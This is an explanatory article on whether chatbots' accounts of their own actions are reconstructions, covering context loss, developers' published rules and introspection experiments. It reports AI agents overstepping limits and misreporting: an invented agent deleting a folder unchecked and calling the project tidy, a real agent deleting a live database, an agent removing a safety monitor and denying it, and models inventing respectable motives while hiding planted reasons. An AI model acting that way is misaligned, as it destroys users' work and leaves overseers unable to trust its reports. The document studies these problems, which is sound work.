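# Labelling chatbots' explanations of themselves as reconstructions: training, interface design and what users make of it

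## What a chatbot draws on when it explains itself

A self-explanation is a chatbot's account of how or why it produced an earlier answer or action. Users ask for one with questions like "why did you recommend this?" or "why did you change my file?", and the reply usually reads like a memory. But the language model (the program that generates the chatbot's text) has usually inferred a reason from the text of the conversation, much as a stranger reading the same text would. There are two main ways to let users know this. Developers can train the model to say so in its answers, with phrases such as "going by the transcript", or they can build an interface that shows a log of the system's actions next to the model's account of them. Both depend on what information the model has when a user asks for an explanation.

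### An agent deletes a folder

Take an invented case. A user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. An agent is a chatbot that can act as well as talk: the model writes a tool call, which is a request such as "list the files in this folder", and the surrounding software carries it out and pastes the result back into the conversation. The agent lists the project's files, opens two of them, searches the code for any mention of a folder named "old-exports", gets no matches, and deletes the folder without opening it. Then it reports that the project is tidy. The folder held the only copy of last year's survey data. "Why did you do that?" the user types. (Real agents have done worse: in July 2025 one on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's live database.)

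At that moment the model receives a new input and generates text that continues it. All the text it can refer to must fit in its context window, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares to a "working memory". According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in a request counts towards the window: the developer's standing instructions, every message, the tool results, any documents, and the definitions of the tools. What matters for a self-explanation is the record, which consists of the messages, tool calls and tool results, plus any of the model's earlier reasoning that the software has kept. Here the record includes, in order, the request to tidy up, the empty search result, the delete command, the agent's cheerful report and the user's question.

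The user's screen and the model's context window do not contain the same material. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window also includes instruction files, saved notes and rules that load alongside particular files, none of which appear in the user's terminal. If one of those files contains the line "keep the repository lean", the model can cite a reason that the user has never seen. The window can also lack material. Claude Code can hand research to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own window, which returns only a summary and a little metadata. If a subagent had inspected old-exports and reported "unused", the main model would have that conclusion but not the material the subagent had read.

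### When parts of the record are gone

Many current models write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Our agent's trace may contain a line like "old-exports looks like build output, safe to remove". That line would be the best available evidence of why the agent removed the folder, but it may no longer be in the context window.

Whether a chatbot can draw on its earlier reasoning when it explains itself depends on the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, newer Claude models (from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards in those two lines) keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default. Older ones keep it only for the current turn. Anthropic's servers remove it when the user sends a new message, even if that message is "why did you do that?" OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes a similar change. By default, its models before GPT-5.6 answer without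 the reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models include whatever is available. Developers can override these defaults on many models.

Switching models can also lose the earlier reasoning. A Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other Claude models, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the servers drop unreadable reasoning without any error, after which "Claude answers without that reasoning". A router or an automatic fallback after a refusal can switch models without the user choosing it. The user may then be asking a model that never deleted anything to explain the deletion, and it will very likely still answer "I deleted it because...".

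The user can't fill the gap by reading the reasoning trace, because neither company's developer interface returns the raw text. Anthropic offers a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. On its newer models, developers get this summary only if they request it.

The model can lose more of the record in long sessions. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional setting that clears old tool results once the conversation passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The setting keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a placeholder, leaving the tool call in place. If this happens to our agent, the model can see that it searched for old-exports but not what the search returned. It will probably infer that the search found nothing, since it went on to delete the folder, but it would be just as likely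 to infer this if the search had found four matches and the agent had ignored them. The user's own application still holds the full history, so the user is better placed than the model to find out what happened.

Compaction goes further and replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and the developer can choose to keep the last few turns word for word. Compaction is part of normal use. Claude Code compacts automatically as its window fills, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, relies on compaction to work across several windows, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

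In one of Anthropic's versions, the summary replaces the whole history, and Claude then works from it "as if it were the original conversation history". Anthropic says this method is a poor fit for tasks that need precise recall of early details. Its default instructions for writing the summary include recording "Decisions made and their rationale". The summary of our session might therefore contain the line "Removed old-exports (unused build output)". When the user asks why, the model finds that reason in its window and repeats it, apparently from the record. But the model wrote the line itself during compaction, from whatever was in its window then, so a guess about a motive now looks like documentation.

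OpenAI's compaction leaves outsiders even less to check. According to the company's documentation, as a developer quoted it in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps the user's messages verbatim and replaces the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. OpenAI describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

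So the label "based on the transcript" can itself be untrue. After full compaction, the context window no longer contains the transcript of the deletion, and a model that claims to be consulting it misdescribes its source, even if its story about the folder is right. "Based on a summary of our earlier session" would be accurate. A model has some chance of describing its source correctly when tool results have been removed, because the placeholder shows that something is missing. This is harder when reasoning has been stripped, because Anthropic's servers process the conversation as though the reasoning had never existed, so nothing in the window marks the gap.

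### Claims about what and claims about why

Almost any answer to the user will mix claims about what happened with claims about why. If the agent says it searched the code, got no matches and deleted old-exports without opening it, those are claims about what happened, and they can be settled by checking the tool log. The surrounding software writes this list of the agent's actions and their results, so the model's account of events has no influence on it. "I took the folder for leftover build output" is a claim about why, and no entry in the log corresponds to it.

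The log can rule out some explanations of why an agent acted. If the agent says "I deleted it because the search found no references" but the log shows that the search ran after the deletion, the explanation is false. If the search ran first, the explanation could be true, but the order is weak evidence, because the agent might have deleted any folder with "old" in its name, whatever the search returned. To find out, someone would have to run the task many more times with the name or the search result changed, and see whether the agent still deletes the folder. Researchers can do this, but a user with a missing folder usually can't.

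A reasoning trace, if one survives, helps only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it names what influenced the output. For example, if a model writes about build output in its trace and then deletes a folder, the trace shows that the model wrote about build output before the deletion, but not whether that thought influenced the deletion.

### Reconstruction and introspection

A reconstruction is a self-explanation that the model infers from the record and general knowledge, and that an outside reader of the same record could also have produced. An example is "No code referred to the folder, so I removed it." A reconstruction may well be correct. A model that reads its reason off a surviving trace is also reconstructing, though from better evidence, since anyone else with the trace could do the same.

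Introspection is a report about an internal state that is accurate, is caused by that state, and could not be inferred from the conversation record alone. These conditions correspond to what Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls accuracy, grounding and internality. A model that describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) is accurate, but the report lacks grounding if the model learned the sentence in training and may not have consulted any internal state. If a model infers that it is thinking about bread only from reading its own repeated mentions of bread, the report lacks internality. Lindsey adds a fourth condition, that the model must represent the state to itself before describing it, but concedes that the experiments do not show this directly.

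In the case of the deleted folder, the model might report that it had taken the folder for a cache of temporary files, although nothing in the record suggests temporary files. This could count as introspection if a pattern representing temporary files was active in the network at the time of the deletion, and a different pattern would have led to a different report. The user can't confirm this from the conversation. Introspection and inference are easy to confuse even in the laboratory. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, found that models detect artificially planted states partly through direct access and partly by inferring that something about the prompt looks odd.

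People also reconstruct their reasons when they explain themselves. The best-known evidence comes from 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) reviews. Shoppers explaining why they had picked a pair of stockings seemed unaware that its position on display had swayed them, and denied it when the researchers suggested it. In such cases people's explanations closely matched the guesses of outside observers, which suggested to Nisbett and Wilson that both groups were applying the same everyday theories of behaviour. The evidence remains contentious, and Nisbett and Wilson limited their claim to the causes of behaviour. They accepted that people know their current sensations and attitudes well.

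### Why "no access" is too strong

In the early days of ChatGPT, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick warned readers against asking chatbots to explain themselves. He had asked one to give fantasy characters chess ratings and then justify them, and got plausible nonsense. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* states, "The system has no way of explaining its decisions". The warning was sound practical advice at the time, but the quoted claim is too strong as a description of how the technology works. So is the common variant that a model has no access to its earlier processing.

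A language model writes one token at a time. For every token already in the window, each layer computes a key, which indicates what information the token contains, and a value, which carries that information. The software stores these keys and values in the KV cache. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes, the model writes the next token by computing a query for the current position, comparing it with all the stored keys, and taking a weighted mix of the stored values. Roughly, the mix at position t is the sum of a(t, j) × v(j) over all positions j up to t, where v(j) is the value at position j and the weight a(t, j) depends on how well the query at t matches the key at j.

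The model computed those stored numbers during earlier processing, and they do not change afterward. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally that later text does not alter the states at earlier positions, and that the accumulated keys and values make up an exact internal state of the system. So if the conversation is intact when the model begins "I deleted old-exports because", the model is drawing on numbers it computed when it wrote the delete command. If the server has discarded those numbers, running the same text through the same network reproduces them, apart from rounding.

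The qualification "if the conversation is intact" matters because each state depends on all the text before it. If the reasoning before the delete command is removed, the network has to recompute every later position without it, so the states at the command are no longer the ones that produced it. If the session is compacted, the command's own positions are gone.

A model that has access to its cached states may still be unable to report on them. There is some evidence that models can do this a little. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the cached states of an earlier turn. With suitable prompting, a mid-sized open model detected it about 40% of the time, and it reported a planted concept less than 1% of the time when there was none. Lindsey calls the capacity "highly unreliable". Detecting a planted concept is also very different from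 knowing why one deleted a folder. It seems fair to say that a model may have partial access to its earlier processing but can seldom report on it dependably, and that a user can't tell from an ordinary answer whether it has done so.

### Four answers to the user

Here are four replies to "why did you do that?", all consistent with the same events.

| Form | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled | "I deleted old-exports because it was leftover build output that the project no longer needed." |
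| Confidence hedge | "I'm not certain, but I think I deleted old-exports because it was leftover build output that the project no longer needed." |
| Source label | "Going by the log, I searched the code for old-exports, got no matches, and deleted the folder without opening it. The log gives no reason. That I took it for leftover build output is my inference from those steps." |
| Standing notice only | The unlabelled answer, above a fixed line at the bottom of the window: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |

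The unlabelled answer gives the user a motive and a false statement about the folder's contents, both worded as a firsthand account. Nothing in it suggests that the agent never looked inside the folder.

A confidence hedge, wording about how sure the model is, makes an explanation sound less certain but still like a memory. People say "I think I deleted it because" when their memory is hazy, so the user may reasonably conclude that the model dimly remembers the decision. The hedge also casts as much doubt on the deletion as on the reason for it, although only the reason is uncertain.

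With the source label, wording about what the explanation is based on, the user learns that the events come from a log they can open and that the motive is a guess they could make almost as well. They also learn the most useful fact in the case, that the agent deleted the folder without opening it. The label has to be true. If compaction has removed the log from the context window, saying "going by the log" adds a second error. Saying "I have no access to why I did it" would overstate the agent's lack of access, because it presents as fact a stronger claim than the technology supports.

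The standing notice is about mistakes in general and is the same under every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help the user decide how far to believe this one. A user could take it seriously, check whether old-exports really was build output, and still believe that the model had remembered its reason.

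## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules say about self-explanation

The reply with the source label was the most informative of the four replies to the user with the missing folder. Whether a chatbot includes such a label depends partly on what its developer trains it to do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long model spec, which is a developer's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. Both companies want their models to be honest about what they did and how sure they are, but readers mostly have to work out from those general rules whether a model should also write something like "the log gives no reason, so this motive is my inference". OpenAI probably came closest to asking for this in October 2026, with a rule on how a model should answer questions about its use of context.

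### From uncertainty phrases to audit trails

OpenAI released a first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May 2024. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the draft drew on documents the company already used internally and on its experience designing model behaviour.

The draft suggested that a model could say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "I believe" when its guess might well be wrong. These phrases express confidence, so they work for a question like "how many people lived in this town in 1890?", where the user mainly needs to know how far to trust the number. They work less well for self-explanations because they don't indicate where the explanation came from.

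In September 2025 OpenAI added principles to its *Model Spec* that an agent should work within an agreed scope, minimise irreversible actions and disclose any it takes. The October version (2025) also has sections called "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". Under these rules a model should be forthright about its actions and, if the user asks, give a fuller audit trail (a step-by-step account that someone can check).

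That standard is demanding for claims about what happened, but weaker than it looks for claims about why. Lying means saying something one believes to be false, or deliberately withholding something to mislead. A model that infers the motive "it was leftover build output" from its record may be doing neither, since nothing in its context window contradicts that motive. Its explanation can therefore be false without breaking a rule against lying, just as an honest but mistaken witness does not commit perjury. The instruction to "express uncertainty" does apply to such an explanation, but a model can satisfy it by adding "I think".

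The definitions near the start of OpenAI's October 2025 text contain some of the most useful material for judging a self-explanation. ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this has happened or which parts the model can still see. The passage is only a definition and does not require the model to tell the user.

OpenAI also lets developers send a model any sequence of messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. A developer might insert one as an example of a good answer. If the user later asks "why did you say that?", the inserted answer appears in the conversation as the model's own, and the model explains text it didn't generate. The application sets the role on each message, so the role doesn't prove who wrote it.

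The same version contains a case very similar to the deleted folder, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This is good advice for preventing the deletion, but it doesn't help with the explanation afterwards.

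OpenAI also commits, for products such as ChatGPT, to giving people transparency into the important "rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour. It says it does this primarily by publishing the Model Spec, so the reasons it has in mind are its own reasons for general policies. A user who wants to know why an agent deleted a particular folder won't find the answer there.

### Reasoning that a model may use but not show

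OpenAI's October 2025 rules classify a model's hidden reasoning as privileged. The model can use this reasoning to guide what it does but should not reveal it, and users and developers get a summary at most. OpenAI says it keeps the reasoning private for competitive reasons and because the reasoning may include unaligned content, such as thoughts about answers that would break the company's policies.

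This is in tension with the duty to be forthright about actions. Suppose the agent's trace survives and contains the line from the earlier example, "old-exports looks like build output, safe to remove". When the user asks why the folder is gone, the model can comply with both rules by giving the gist ("I took it for build output") without quoting the trace. But the user can't tell whether that explanation came from the trace or was a guess based on the empty search result, because the wording would be the same either way.

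A source label could separate the two. "My earlier reasoning described the folder as build output" is accurate and useful, but it also discloses part of the trace, and the more precise the label, the closer it comes to revealing what OpenAI wants to keep hidden. A cautious model might cite the tool log instead, but that label would be false if the motive came from the trace.

The conflict is worse when the trace is embarrassing. A trace containing "checking the contents would take too long, the user probably won't notice" might well count as unaligned content, which is one of OpenAI's grounds for hiding traces, but it is also what the user would want to know. Together, the two rules seem to permit the model to admit that it skipped the check while declining to show its reasoning. They don't permit it to make up a more flattering motive, though an outsider can't enforce that limit without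 the trace.

Confidential instructions cause the same difficulty. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message, may be the real cause of an action. Users may not know that these instructions exist. OpenAI can also insert its own system messages, and even the application's developer may not know about those. A model that followed a confidential instruction to keep projects small can't fully explain the deletion without mentioning the instruction.

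Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began publishing Grok's in May 2025. So if a chatbot in one of these apps says it did something because of a standing instruction, the user can look the instruction up. Many other businesses build products on the same models, but they usually keep their prompts private, so users can't check them.

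### OpenAI's 2026 revisions

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's release notes give only the title, so they don't establish whether the section was meant to cover a model's explanations of its past behaviour. It could, since a model's ability to report its own reasons is limited, but it could also be about ordinary matters, such as whether the model can open a file or browse the web.

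The same update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which may matter more because questions about why something happened nearly always contain a premise. "Why did you delete old-exports to save space?" presupposes that saving space was the aim, and a model that accepts this will probably produce a fluent paragraph about disk usage. Even "Why did you do that?" assumes that the model answering is the one that acted, which can be false after a switch of models. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model is active when they ask, but the active model may not be the one that took the action.

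OpenAI published a larger revision on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that models taking more consequential actions need to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. The revision reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an honest and transparent model tells the truth about its knowledge, its actions and its doubts. A self-explanation involves all three. The agent that deleted a folder would have to be truthful about what its record contains, about the deletion, and about its motive, of which it should be uncertain.

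The most relevant new section, "Consider context carefully", covers earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should fully and accurately answer questions about how it used context, distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know whether that is true.

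The last two rules follow the same logic as a source label, since they require the model to keep evidence separate from its own conclusions. However, they apply to the model's memory and its assumptions about the user. Confusing a preference the user stated with one the model inferred leads to bad personalisation. The distinction could naturally extend to the model's own motives, with "the log shows" marking evidence and "I infer" marking conclusions, but that extension is an inference from the rule. Cornelißen's examples don't go that far, because they involve using context well at the time rather than explaining an action afterwards. In one, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user when the bank details have changed. In another, a draft message to colleagues must not reveal a pregnancy that the user mentioned in an earlier chat.

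The rule about answering questions on context does apply directly to self-explanation, and it may require more than a model can deliver. Say a chatbot recommends a vegetarian restaurant, and the user asks whether it relied on a saved memory. The model can check whether its context window includes a note that the user is vegetarian. A full and accurate answer about whether the note affected the recommendation would need either introspection or a second run without the note, because the restaurant might have come up anyway for its popularity. The most a model can usually offer is something like "your saved notes mention that you're vegetarian, which may be why". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model should, where possible, work such information into its answers silently or naturally, so users will often have to ask whether it was used.

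Mowshowitz reports that the revision also has a new section on human oversight, which says the model should make its actions legible and flag evidence of misalignment. Actions are legible when people can follow them, and an accurate tool log helps greatly with that. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases. Self-explanation is a difficult case because the reply that sounds most helpful, a confident first-person reason, is often the least well supported.

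OpenAI has loosened its principle on controlling and communicating side effects. The principle used to be at root level, the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, which nobody can override in a conversation. It is now at user level, so it still applies by default, but a user or developer can explicitly switch it off. A user could tell an agent not to report deletions, for example. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but relays an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

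### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, explains the company's thinking to Claude more than it lists rules. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's Model Spec sets out principles of action while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened this difference. Anthropic's guidance on self-explanation is therefore spread over several passages on honesty, professional conduct and Claude's nature.

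As part of honesty, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. A self-explanation can break this rule either way. "I deleted it because it was build output" is too confident about both the motive and the folder's contents, while "I can't really know what I did" is not confident enough when the tool log is in the context window. Anthropic has found that its own models hedge too much.

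Anthropic also lists standards of a conscientious professional that Claude should meet, including honesty about what it did and did not do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. Because this standard includes what Claude did not do, it covers the agent's failure to open the folder in the folder case.

Anthropic also says Claude should be transparent about its reasoning. The reasoning Claude writes before an answer can be exploratory, but it should reflect what really drives its behaviour. This rule is about whether a reasoning trace is faithful, whereas OpenAI's rule on privileged reasoning is about who may read one. If Claude followed Anthropic's rule, a trace would be good evidence of its motives, but only while the trace still existed.

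The constitution also acknowledges that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate. This passage seems the most favourable to labelling, and it fits the experimental evidence that models detect their own internal states only unreliably. However, expressing this uncertainty does not quite amount to labelling an explanation's source. "I'm not sure my introspection is accurate" implies that the model examined its internal states and got an unclear result, when it has probably only read the record. "I'm inferring this from the search result" would correct that impression. Anthropic's general standards of honesty support such a statement, but a model could acknowledge doubts about its introspection without making it.

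### The deleted folder under both sets of rules

Both companies' rules apply to the folder case before the user asks anything. The agent's first message said that the project was tidy but did not mention that the agent had permanently deleted a folder without looking inside. OpenAI's principle on side effects calls for disclosing an irreversible action, and so does Anthropic's standard of honesty about what Claude did and did not do. An agent that followed either document would have written "I deleted old-exports, which I had not opened" in its first report. The user might then have learned about the survey data while a backup was still available.

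When the user asks "why did you do that?", the rules largely determine the factual part of the answer. The agent has to admit the deletion and its failure to check the contents. If the user wants more detail, OpenAI's provision for an audit trail is a reason to list the steps in order. The user can check these facts against the tool log, so a breach of the rules would be easy to prove.

How the rules apply to the motive is much less clear. Under either document, the agent should not present a guess as a certainty, but "I think I deleted it because it was leftover build output" arguably satisfies both. It expresses uncertainty, as OpenAI asks, and it is not a lie if nothing in the record contradicts it. Anthropic's calibration standard might require more doubt about whether the folder was build output, since the agent never looked. A stronger hedge, such as "I may be wrong, but I believe",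 could meet that standard, but the user would still not know that the agent inferred the motive from three lines of a log.

The first-person wording is arguably misleading in itself. "I deleted it because" implies a kind of knowledge that the model usually lacks, and a false impression can break an honesty rule even if every word is defensible. On this strict but reasonable reading, both documents already require a source label. One objection is that people talk this way about their own motives all the time, and nobody calls it deception when they turn out to be wrong. That objection is somewhat weakened because listeners know roughly how far to trust a person's account of their motives, whereas many have no idea how a chatbot produces one. Still, a developer who wants the label can't count on a model to derive it from a general duty of honesty. A worked example would be more dependable,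 with the user's question, the log and an answer in which the source of each part is labelled.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's general principles fully deal with a damaged record. After compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, honesty about what it knows should lead the model to say that it is working from a summary and to treat any motive recorded there as an earlier claim, not as established fact. But if the software has removed reasoning without a trace, the model can't report the loss unless the surrounding software flags the removal.

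### Rules, tests and actual behaviour

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the document is a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way, and the company repeated the point with the October revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sets that admission beside OpenAI's disclosure the week before that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The denial was a false claim about what happened, and the rules cover such claims better than they cover other parts of self-explanation.

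OpenAI's test suite for the Model Spec, Model Spec Evals, has 596 prompts across 225 focus areas, an average of between two and three per area. A test of self-explanation would need a staged record, an action with a known cause, a question about that action, and a grader who scores claims about events separately from claims about motive. The suite's size doesn't show whether it includes such a test. Even if it does, a handful of prompts could hardly cover intact logs, cleared tool results, compacted sessions and switched models, so a high overall score would be weak evidence that a model explains itself honestly.

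Other developers are publishing rules too; Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own in September 2026. As more of these documents appear, users and businesses will want to check whether models follow them. Cornelißen suggests testing OpenAI's new context rules by asking the model why it personalised an answer, since the Model Spec requires it to be able to explain this honestly. This test can mislead, because a model can give a clear and sensible explanation whether or not it is true. A better test would be to ask the original question several times with memory on and several times with it off, see whether the answers differ, and then compare any difference with the model's explanation.

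## Experiments on whether models' accounts match their processing

Researchers check a model's explanation of itself by changing something that affects its output and seeing whether the explanation reflects the change. Asking a question with memory on and then with memory off is a small version of this test. The results bear on whether developers can truthfully label self-explanations as reconstructions, because the label would be false if models regularly observed and reported what caused their output. For ordinary questions about motives, the label is very probably true. But in a few laboratory experiments, models have reported things about their internal states that nobody could have learned from the text.

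### How a model added 36 and 59

One of the clearest mismatches involves simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, adds 36 and 59. They found that it uses two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum and another that works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

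Anyone who learned addition at school could have given that explanation without seeing the model's workings. Claude had presumably learned it from texts that explain addition, while the method it used developed separately in training. The label "This is how addition is usually done" would have been accurate. An expression of uncertainty about the answer would have been less useful, because the model had good reason to be confident in its answer and was wrong only about its method.

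### Hints that models leave out of their reasoning

In the addition example, the model wrote out no reasoning. If a model writes "carry the 1" in its trace before answering, it did write out that step, but the trace may still omit something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that traces did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

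Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which came out in December 2025. So some newer models do much better than the 2025 results suggest. The comparison is rough, though, because three ways of grading the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also didn't test any of the current leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

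How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint, so a single faithfulness score for a model can hide differences. Models mentioned sycophantic hints, which invite the model to agree with the user, only 53.9% of the time, and that kind of influence is surely common in ordinary chats. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

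The gap between traces and answers may be Young's most important result for users. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer will often not learn about the hint. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. The gap may also arise because answers are shorter than traces and usually leave out most of the reasoning.

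If a model later explains itself by reading a trace that omits the hint, its explanation will probably omit the hint too. A suspicious outside reader might do better, because they could spot the hint in the prompt.

### Asking why after planting a reason

Hint tests check what a model writes before it answers, whereas users ask for an explanation afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested something closer to the case of the deleted folder. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without intervention, the models included the expected name, here Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace saying that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The model continued as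 if it had written the sentence itself, and usually left Einstein out. The researchers then asked it, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

They also tried an extreme version in which the planted reason was hatred of humans. The table shows the share of replies that gave the planted reason, averaged over 50 such lists.

| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
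| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

In most of the other replies, the models made up a respectable criterion, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields.

If the software had removed the old trace, a model could fail to mention the planted reason simply because it couldn't see it. Qwen3-235B must have seen it, since it could hardly have guessed the point about pseudoscience 71% of the time. Models may have rarely mentioned the extreme reason more because they were reluctant to repeat it than because they didn't know it, since developers train chatbots not to say hateful things. The rates may also be somewhat too low if models were questioned when the planted reason hadn't worked. Hao and colleagues say they asked only when it had, but they count 30,000 follow-ups, one for every planted reason. DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected name in 44% of the plausible cases,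 and a model that listed Einstein had no omission to explain.

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity as it gave its explanations and found patterns associated with sycophancy and, less strongly, with dishonesty. This is weak evidence of deliberate concealment, because the finding is a correlation in the smallest of the three models and a polite reply to a complaint might well produce similar patterns.

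It would be accurate to label the story about diversity of fields "This is a reconstruction", because anyone who saw only the list could have invented it, but false to label it "Going by my earlier reasoning". So having a good source in the context window doesn't guarantee that the model used it. Even the models that admitted the planted reason were probably reconstructing it from the trace.

### Planting a concept in the activations

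The best evidence that models' accounts are sometimes more than reconstructions comes from concept injection, the method used in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers add a concept to a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, without changing the text. If the model then reports the concept, it can't have learned of it by reading the conversation.

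To plant the concept "bread", Lindsey first recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average of the activations for 100 other words, which leaves a list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents bread:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Next, he added this vector to the activations at one layer of the network while the model read a different prompt:

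new activation = old activation + strength × v(bread)

That prompt told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its mind on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before it mentioned bread and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Injecting the vectors also didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

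The design follows from the study's four criteria for introspection. Claude's description of carrying the 1 would fail the first, accuracy. The injections test for grounding, because a grounded report should change when the planted concept changes. Internality requires the model to detect the concept before mentioning it, so that it can't infer the concept from its own words.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, excludes reports that come only from an impulse to say a word. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" without having noticed anything, because "love" was the most likely word to end the sentence. That impulse is less help in answering a yes-or-no question.

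The 20% figure also depends on telling the model what to look for. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. A user asking about a deleted folder doesn't tell the model which internal state to inspect. Newer models may do better, since the two most capable models in the study did best. Among the others, though, capability made little difference.

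### Did the model mean to say it?

Another experiment in the same study is closer to a user asking a model about its past behaviour. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before the answer, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Planting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect.

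So the model's verdict depended partly on what it had computed before the forced word, not just on whether "bread" fitted the sentence. This is real but limited access to earlier processing. However, when the model accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for choosing it. One reply can therefore contain both an observation ("I meant to say it") and an invention ("because the sentence reminded me of..."). Likewise, an agent might have some access to whether it intended a deletion but still have to guess why.

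### What models detect

Later experiments suggest that models often detect that something is odd without identifying what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice something real and then make up its content.

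Their controls suggest that some of Qwen's detections may have been spurious. At one setting, Qwen under injection claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so the effect didn't disappear.

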